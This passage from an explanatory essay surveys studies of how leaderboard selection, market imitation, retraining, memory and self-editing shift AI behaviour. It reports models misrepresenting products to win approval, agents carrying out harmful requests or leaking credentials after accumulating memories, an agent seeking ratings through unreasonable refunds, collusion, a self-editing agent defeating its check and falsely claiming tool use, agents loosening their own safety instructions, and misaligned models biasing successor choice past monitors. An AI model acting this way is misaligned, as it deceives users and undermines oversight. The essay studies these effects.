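Developers can also compare candidates on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that an undisclosed policy let a few favoured companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

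Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates how good the winner is, because the winner has usually been lucky too. If 27 equally good variants each received a score with a random error, the best score would exceed the true value by about 2.0 standard errors on average, compared with about 0.85 for three variants. Choosing the winner would not improve the model in either case.

Real variants, however, differ in how much voters like them. If this true appeal varied as much as the random errors did, the best of 27 variants would score about 2.8 standard errors above the average, and half of that lead would be real. That half would come from whatever voters like, which could include accuracy, a friendly tone or flattery. Singh and colleagues measured scores and access to data, not honesty or other values, so we can't tell from their study which of these traits private testing favoured.

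Companies can also use Arena votes for training. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Companies with more Arena data can therefore both choose the variant that voters prefer and train later variants to please those voters.

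The effect on AI in use could be smaller than the effect on the rankings because, as Singh and colleagues note, the version on the leaderboard may not be the one that customers can use. A company could win votes with a variant that is more charming than the one it sells.

The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena. They also say that the organisers' choices may have built up gradually, under pressure from large providers. They recommend making every submitted score permanent and public, and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Permanent scores would also give outsiders a record of the candidates that a developer rejected, which they rarely have now.

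### Both routes in one filter

Discarding candidate models is selection among fixed systems, whereas retraining changes the systems themselves. In Sober's classroom example, discarding is like the admission test and retraining is like the teaching, which may be good or may only prepare children for the test.

The Price equation can divide the change in the worked example in the same way. Each candidate scores 1 if it is misaligned and 0 if it is sound, and its fitness is 1 if the developer keeps it and 0 otherwise.

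| | Discarding | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned at the start | 10% | 10% |
| Effect of selection among candidates | −7.7 points | +0.5 points |
| Effect of change within candidates | 0 | −4.2 points |
| Misaligned at the end | 2.3% | 6.3% |

Selection slightly raises the misaligned share in the retraining column because the developer drops only the 4.5 sound candidates that failed. The 4 candidates that learned to pass add nothing to the change term because their values stayed the same. If the developer scored candidates by test results instead of true values, it would record all 8 as repaired.

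Most launches combine selection and change. OpenAI changed GPT-4o by training it further with user ratings, then selected the result over the version already in use. It selected again when it restored the earlier version, which was possible only because it had kept that version.

Usage figures for deployed AI don't show this division. Candidates that nobody outside the company uses have no share in the AI population, so the selection term for that population leaves them out. If a developer rejects nine stricter candidates and chooses the laxest as a replacement model, an analyst could conclude that selection played no part in the resulting shift. The filter therefore belongs to both routes, and only the developer's records can show how much each contributed.

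### Models that help choose their successors

People now share these choices with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to its models. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that the company's model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

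Those figures cover research in general and don't show how often Claude decides which run to abandon or which checkpoint to keep. An earlier Anthropic experiment is more relevant because it tested Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step can mean deciding whether to continue a line of work, so this increase gives developers more reason to let models make such decisions.

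The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic's warning that rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". Whether it compounds depends on how a misaligned model uses its influence. Suppose people choose the first model by discarding candidates that fail, as in the worked example, so it has a 2.3% chance of being misaligned. Each released model then helps choose the next from a new batch of 100 candidates. An aligned model does this as well as people did. The table shows the results for three kinds of misaligned model.

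| What a misaligned model does | Chance that the tenth release is misaligned | Chance in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Judges candidates, but can't tell misaligned ones from sound ones | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Judges equally badly, and also designs a batch in which 90 of 100 are misaligned | 14% | 19% |
| Always picks a successor that shares its values | 21% | Approaches 100% |

A model that judges release candidates badly but doesn't design them does little lasting harm, because most of the next batch is sound anyway. The risk is much greater if the model also designs the candidates. Misaligned values then can't be lost once they appear, so even a small chance of error at each release eventually leads to a line of misaligned models. This can happen even if no released model changes and customers don't prefer the misaligned ones.

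Faster research would bring future releases sooner. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

Developers check what their research agents do. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out, and Reuters reported that in August 2026 Anthropic blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Such screening can stop an agent from deleting a file, but a biased recommendation to keep one checkpoint over another may look like ordinary research. To detect the bias, someone would have to test the rejected checkpoint too, preferably with a test that the agent neither designed nor trained on.

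Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to the company's own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could compare rejected candidates with released ones if the company keeps both. They might also interpret the same evidence differently from the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

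## Experiments that select among unchanging AI agents

Unlike outsiders studying a developer's choices, researchers who run their own selection experiments can record every system that becomes less common as well as those that spread. Most of these experiments use released models with fixed weights, and the models or instructions that succeed in a game or simulated market are copied more.

### Users who copy successful peers

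In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, 512 simulated users each have an assistant that plays games for them. The users differ in which of three models they use and whether they give it a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude. Each model wrote strategies for each attitude in plain language and then turned them into programs. A program can react to other players' moves, but it never changes.

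The experiments use three games. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and everyone receives an equal share of twice the total contributed. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the players give up 1 unit each. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless too many of them harvest heavily.

The researchers first ran the programs against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in short four-player games. The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative, first with the Collective attitude and then with the Selfish one.

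| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

In each generation of the main simulation, users play four games in random groups. Each user then looks at one random peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude:

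> chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the selection strength, β, is 1. A user therefore copies an equally successful peer 50% of the time and a peer with the largest possible payoff advantage 73% of the time. A user's model and attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random, which keeps all six combinations available. Without selection, half the users would be Collective on average.

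The next table shows where the population settled after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the players' total payoff, on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
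| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini with the Selfish attitude reached 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. Part of the reason is that someone who contributes a unit to the public good gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also help cooperation because some happen to contain only Collective users, who do well together.

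Stronger selection usually left fewer Collective users. In groups of 64, their share was between 23% and 36% when β, the strength of selection, was 0.25, and between 3% and 6% when it was 4. But welfare could rise even as their share fell. In the common resource game with groups of four, raising β from 1 to 4 cut their share from 56% to 12%, while welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Gemini's Selfish programs had taken over, and in small groups they managed the stock well.

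This design slightly mixes selection with change within systems. A user who keeps the same model but copies a peer's attitude has edited one system's instructions, which is change within a system under the convention adopted earlier. If each combination of model and attitude instead counts as a separate system, the whole shift is selection.

### Rivals in one group or in many

Although large groups hurt cooperation in that study, a large population can help it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five released models play a collective risk game in mixed groups, then used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, everyone risks losing what they kept.

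Within any one group, members that contribute less earn more on average. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which typically contributed its fair share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. At a 90% risk of loss, groups of the favoured models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random.

In a population of 30, players also compared themselves with members of other groups, so ruining one's own group became a disadvantage. When the risk of loss was 50% or 90%, selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its share. At a 10% risk, Qwen won in both populations.

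Neither weights nor instructions changed during selection, so this is an unusually clean test of selection among fixed systems. Removing one of the five candidates could change which one won. In a real market, launching or retiring a model could likewise change which of the other models is selected. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved towards defection when individuals competed, but stayed cooperative when whole groups competed.

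### Repeated games between two players

Cooperation does better when an agent can respond to a particular opponent's behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. When they play repeatedly, each can punish the other's defections.

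*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), a forerunner of the 512-user study, had language models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for this game and let the three attitudes compete. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and three styles of prompt. Each population had 12 agents, and successful attitudes replaced others until only one was left.

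When the attitudes started with equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The aggressive one won 2% to 27% of runs, compared with 33% expected by chance. When each move had a 10% chance of accidentally flipping, the aggressive attitude's share of wins rose in every combination, to between 14% and 40%. When aggressive agents also started with eight of the 12 places, with the same chance of flipping, they won 52% to 77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance. The accidental flips therefore mostly removed cooperation's advantage and gave aggression little advantage.

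Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why these results are so much better than those for 512 users. One plausible reason is that a player in an anonymous group of 64 can't punish a defector without also punishing everyone else.

The rules of a game can also change which model spreads. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini in tournaments with ten classic strategies. Each entrant started with two of the 24 places, and those with above-average scores gained more. When a match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, which left little time to punish a player for not cooperating, Gemini cooperated 2% of the time and grew to 16 places. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and died out. When the chance was 10%, GPT-4o mini grew to three places and Gemini stayed at two. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only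 once, so the smaller changes may be due to luck.

Gemini, with the same weights, cooperated 85% of the time in the longer matches. Anyone who had tested it only in those matches would have badly misjudged what would spread in the short ones.

Other studies varied the agents' instructions. In one game in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), copies of the model Kimi-K2 told to maximise their payoff outcompeted copies told to cooperate or deceive. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents copied one another's assigned strategies. Defectors took over by the second round of copying when the prompts gave no figures for punishment, but a cooperative strategy took over when a punished agent lost six units and the punisher lost only one.

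### When new agents rewrite what they inherit

An influential early experiment combined selection among agents with rewriting of their strategies. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient receives twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. The experiment ran for ten generations.

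Average resources grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shrank in all five with GPT-4o. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and several runs improved before collapsing. Small differences at the start may have affected the outcomes. In the three Claude runs where resources grew, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

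Selection may explain only part of this. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while GPT-4o's were often less so. Such a bias in rewriting would change the population even if survival were random, and Vallinder and Hughes say they could not rule this bias out.

Later work suggests that the ranking of developers was temporary. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested, though in a different game. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, cooperation persisted among 50 GPT-4o agents over 100 generations of copied and altered prompts, but its stability depended on which agents met and on the language of the prompts. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) further mixes selection with change within individual agents, because its language-model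 agents learn from observed outcomes and vote on shared rules instead of copying fixed strategies.

### Selection against an agent's own training

Vallinder and Hughes told their agents that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could plan for selection. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed with much simpler learners that selection can also bring out behaviour that each individual's training discourages. They studied systems that influence their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that makes its users' tastes easier to predict.

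In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a unit more now but lowers the next reward by one unit. The researchers trained learners only on the immediate reward, and with ordinary training the learners learned to defect, as intended.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this change, learners in large populations often cooperated with their future selves. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5, so selection copies the cooperators. This often outweighed each learner's own training, which favours defection. Cooperation was the unwanted result here because it meant accepting a lower reward now to influence later rounds.

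Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Adding selection among 20 learners made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. They tried moving learners between environments so that when one learner gave up reward, a different learner would benefit. This nearly eliminated the effect in the simple tests but did not work in the recommender.

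Selection was not the only possible cause of the cooperation, because a different learning method with no population produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs. The learners' weights also kept changing between rounds of copying, so the experiment shows what selection can add to training but not what selection does alone.

### A market that charged for words

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), the closest later test on language models, removed the learning. It used populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every arithmetic answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, while the other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit per output token.

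Bankrupt agents left the market, and the model replaced each one by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no information about the rules, no feedback and no memory. In a third set of runs, the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
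| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal and copying | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that used 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents with prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" did better, but the model is much more accurate when it writes out its working. Selection for short answers therefore also favored wrong answers, although the market did not reward mistakes. This is the same covariance effect as in the earlier example of ability and controllability.

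The random runs provide the control that Vallinder and Hughes lacked. Accuracy rose in these runs too. That could be chance, since there were only ten of them, or rewording may tend to produce more careful prompts. Rewording might therefore explain some of the improvement under fines, but it can't explain the collapse in accuracy under token charges.

Pilgrim and colleagues liken the agents to Hendrycks's selfish AI when they gave cheap, useless answers. These agents fit his technical definition of selfishness well, because their prompts spread at the customers' expense even though no agent sought to spread them.

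### From simulated markets to real ones

The main designs differ in what selection acted on and in whether anything else changed.

| Study | What varied | What copies inherited | What counted as success | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | Model and attitude | Both | Payoff in group games | Users could change attitude but keep the model |
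| Huynh and colleagues | Model | The model | Payoff in mixed groups | None |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Attitude | The attitude | Payoff against other agents | None |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Models and classic strategies | The same model or strategy | Score per move | Only the record of the current match |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | Survivors' strategies, as advice | Final resources | New agents rewrote the strategies |
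| Krueger and colleagues | Weights and learning rates | Both | Recent reward or accuracy | Weights kept learning |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | A reworded prompt | Profit | Prompts changed only when copied |

These experiments show that a rule for payment or imitation can transform a population's behaviour while every model's weights stay fixed. They do not show which rule real customers follow. In the 512-user study, users know how well their peers are doing and have no brand loyalty or switching costs. Its results indicate where selection would lead but not how long it would take. The simulated developers also never respond to losing customers by releasing a new model or cutting prices.

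Pilgrim and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often customers would have to check answers for careful agents to earn more than careless ones. By the last round, agents in the market with fines used 283 more tokens per answer than those in the market with token charges, and made 84 fewer mistakes per 100 answers. Suppose these two kinds of agent competed in one market, where they were charged for tokens and fined the price of 500 tokens for each mistake a customer caught. The careful agents would earn more only if customers checked at least 67% of answers. If the fine were the price of 5,000 tokens, checking about 7% would be enough. Making the same estimate for real AI services would require data on how often customers check the work and what a mistake costs the seller.

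## Experiments on systems that learn, remember or rewrite themselves

The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets could not learn. But a seller could respond to the same payments by retraining its existing agent, and an agent with a memory could change without retraining. Researchers study such changes by measuring a system's behavior before and after it learns. The learning may change the system's weights, its stored memory, or the code and tools around the model.

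### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model read a product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different biography, chose between the pitches. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning that had led to it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. In the other two tasks, the models wrote campaign statements for simulated voters and social media posts about news articles for simulated readers.

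The table gives results for the version with comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self minus 50%, in percentage points. GPT-4o judged which messages were harmful.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Gain | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
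| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Both models also became more likely to use populist language in campaign statements and to encourage harmful behaviour on social media.

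Here, market pressure changed the systems rather than replacing them. Each model competed only with its earlier version, and no supplier lost customers. The only selection was between pairs of pitches during training. If every seller retrained its model this way, the market could become less honest while market shares stayed the same.

The results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Llama produced only about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. Qwen's misrepresentation rose, but its pitches sold hardly any better. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by 29% while its posts became more popular. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audiences defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

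The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The test did not measure whether buyers would return a case after finding that it wasn't silicone. El and Zou note that real users can check facts and penalise fabrications, which might weaken the effect.

### Training on self-made tasks

Weights can also drift when nobody rewards persuasion. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate their own training tasks. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were less safe after this training than before it on tests of harmful requests or risky situations, and so was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after training with a similar method. When the researchers tested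 two of the Qwen models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, safety declined gradually.

The self-generated training data contained nothing openly harmful. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training and that models tend to revert towards their pre-trained behaviour.

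Some of the decline may be lost ability. After a computer-operating agent trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks, it stopped avoiding phishing sites and carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused. An agent that can't recognise a phishing site has lost a skill, whereas one that recognises a harmful request and now carries it out has changed its priorities. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents that modify themselves commonly lose abilities they had mastered, so a drop in a safety score based only on outcomes may reflect either kind of change.

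Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the Qwen models with additional safety training. Its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still lower than before the self-training.

### Memories of harmless work

An agent's conduct can shift just as clearly when its weights stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven models carry out harmless web or household tasks and store lessons from them. At each step, an agent retrieved the three most relevant lessons. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that agents carried out in one set of tests. The last column shows the results when the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length.

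| Model | No memory | Lessons from harmless tasks | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore mattered much more than the length of the prompt. In household tests repeated every 20 steps, the rate rose early and stayed high, and it did not come back down in longer runs of around 800 steps.

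Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the lessons described how to complete a task, and the agent applied them where it should have stopped. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. Those agents may have been just as willing to do harm before but unable to complete the task, so the rise in completed harmful tasks may overstate the change in their values.

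Memory can also improve behavior. When agents stored their refusals of harmful tasks along with their other lessons, they carried out fewer harmful requests than agents that had stored only successful completions of harmful tasks. However, the GPT-4o agent also completed fewer harmless web tasks, because it had become too ready to refuse.

Shao and colleagues found a larger shift in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before it had any memory to 54.4% after three rounds of summarising strategies from ordinary software repairs. The share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

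### Learning from rewards and from other agents

An agent that remembers being praised can learn to pursue praise. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B and tested it with 10 queries every 10 rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. A single simulation with few test queries shows that an abrupt change can happen, but not how often.

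In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 histories of actions and feedback and gave them to seven models. In an average of 71.8% of cases, the models chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed users or their employer, compared with none when they had no memory. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the figure measures how strongly a bad history can steer a model, not how often real agents acquire one.

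Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave agents a history of easy maths problems, for which a coding tool was usually unnecessary, and then tested them on hard ones. They had trained one version of Qwen3-4B to use the tool appropriately. With no history, this version used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems and got 59.2% right. After five rounds, in which the number of easy problems grew from one to five, it used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems and got 45.2% right. Tool use by GPT-4.1 mini, which had not had this extra training, fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

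The trained agent was not serving its own interests, although Han and colleagues call its behavior "self-interested exploration". Using the tool cost 0.7 units and reasoning without it cost 0.2, while a correct answer to a hard problem earned 5. By those figures, the agent's average profit on a hard problem fell from about 2.5 units to 2.0. It had mistakenly carried a habit over from easy problems to hard ones, and had not acquired a new goal.

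The same researchers had eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly decide whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% if enough agents joined and lost 20% otherwise, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, training against it had reduced its rate from 76.8% to as little as 35.7%, but the rate rose again over three rounds in which every agent saw what the others had done and earned. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and the rate often fell almost to zero.

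Agents that cared only about profit could have behaved this way without changing their values. Such an agent would stay out of collusion while it expected others to stay out, then join after seeing them succeed. The training may have taught the agents to expect little from collusion rather than to reject it.

Experience didn't always weaken the effects of training. In a bargaining game, Han and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B to keep pushing a shared value in their assigned direction. The trained agents rarely broke this rule in any of six rounds, while untrained copies and GPT-4.1 mini broke it increasingly often.

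### Testing with and without memory

An agent with memory may cause more harm over time for reasons other than its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an email agent process 1,867 real messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company heading for collapse. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

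To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved an assistant's memory after every 200 interactions and asked the same 40 questions each time, with and without that memory. They counted a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from the memory. On simulated records from a medical practice and a university, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for memory designs that searched widely through old material. It mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that recalled only recent events. The rate generally still rose when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

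These rates overstate how often violations happen in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen for having caused trouble in a pilot. Many of the violations were mix-ups, such as including one patient's details in a reply to another, which an assistant can make even if it gives privacy as much weight as before.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the same trend in newer agents that run on a user's computer and keep notes in plain files. They tested three Claude models and GPT-5.4 on 20 programming tasks in which the agent's own earlier note could lead it to expose passwords or other credentials. Adding as many as 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes increased exposures in all seven combinations of model and software. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in 10% of tasks on one platform and 30% on another, so the software around a model can affect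 exposure as much as the model does.

Stored facts about a user can also influence decisions they have no bearing on. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or thrift, then had them use software tools for tasks where those traits should not have mattered. The models chose worse settings 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that memories of a user's character also changed how models reasoned about open-ended questions, and that further training reduced the effect but did not remove it.

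### What clearing the memory would undo

The weights stayed fixed in all these memory experiments, so whoever runs the agent could reverse the change by deleting its memory, without the developer's help. Until the memory is deleted, the new behavior may be stable enough to count as a change in the system's values.

A change in the weights persists even if the user deletes every note. The developer can undo it by restoring an earlier checkpoint, but this also removes anything useful the model has learned since. Further training may not work as well, since it only partly repaired the model in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

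Clearing an agent's memory would not always remove its habits, because the agent may already have written them into tools or programs that it will use again. A developer might also train the next model on the agent's records, turning a removable habit into a lasting one. To find out where a change is stored, a tester could repeat the original questions after clearing the memory, and then again after restoring the agent's original code and tools. If the change survives both steps, it is probably in the weights.

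### Rearranging the same model

Shao and colleagues also tested a system that redesigned its own workflow, the sequence of steps through which it uses a model. Over 20 rounds, it searched for the workflow that scored best on ordinary programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-72B as the underlying model. The rate at which it refused requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate at which it successfully produced such code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

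The winning workflow got three answers from the model and combined them, tending to favor the most detailed. This design could explain most of the fall in refusals without any change in the model. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. The calculation is rough because refusals probably cluster on the same requests, but it shows how a harmless-looking design can make a system less likely to refuse.

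The same researchers found that agents often create or adopt insecure tools. Across eight models, agents that made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This is evidence of poor security practice, but without an earlier measurement for comparison it is not evidence that the agents' values shifted.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines selection among systems with change within a line of systems. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The new system tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

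One experiment begins with a single coding agent, built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose weights never change. In each of 80 rounds, the software picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies records of its test performance, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%.

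The parent remains in the archive unchanged, so its offspring are successors, but they inherit every edit their ancestors made, including improved tools for making further edits. Farmer and Belin predicted this "Lamarckian" redesign of offspring. The inherited code also helped when the agents ran on a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19% and the best descendant 59.5%.

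Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler versions of the system to see what each part contributed, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the system had no archive and always edited its latest working version, so a bad edit held back everything after it. In the other, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements in editing could not build on one another, and progress soon slowed. A rule of keeping only the top scorer would have eliminated two of the best agent's ancestors, because they scored lower than their own parents.

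The researchers monitored the agents' performance and changes to the code, and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. This monitoring might not reveal a change in values that did not affect programming scores.

In a separate run of 150 rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in which the agent falsely claimed to have used tools. One descendant made real progress, scoring 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect score after only two edits by defeating the check instead of correcting the fault. Self-editing produced this trick, and selection by score would then have favoured the agent that used it. They report that such gaming was more common when agents could see the code that checked them.

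People still designed the process that chose parents and kept the archive. Later systems change parts of this arrangement. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on whole branches of the family tree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "hyperagents" that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

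### When most proposed edits loosen the rules

*Masked Erosion* (2026) examined 42 edits that self-improving agents proposed to their own safety instructions. An edit took effect only if the changed agent passed an acceptance test. Of the 10 accepted edits, 7 relaxed a safety check, most of them by dropping a check after login or making it conditional. Of the 32 rejected edits, 22 also relaxed one.

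The proportions are nearly equal (70% and 69%), so in this small sample the acceptance test neither favoured looser rules nor filtered them out. The instructions weakened mainly because most proposed edits loosened something, so accepting edits at random would also have weakened them. When the researchers replayed the edits with an AI judge that rejected any weakening of a safeguard, it blocked all seven harmful edits that had been accepted and allowed the other three.

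## What can be observed in deployed AI

In an experiment, researchers can save an agent's memory, replay its edits and test the old version beside the new one. Outsiders who study deployed AI can observe much less. They can see which AI companies businesses pay, what users praise or complain about, and how a model answers a set of questions on a given day.

### Shares of use

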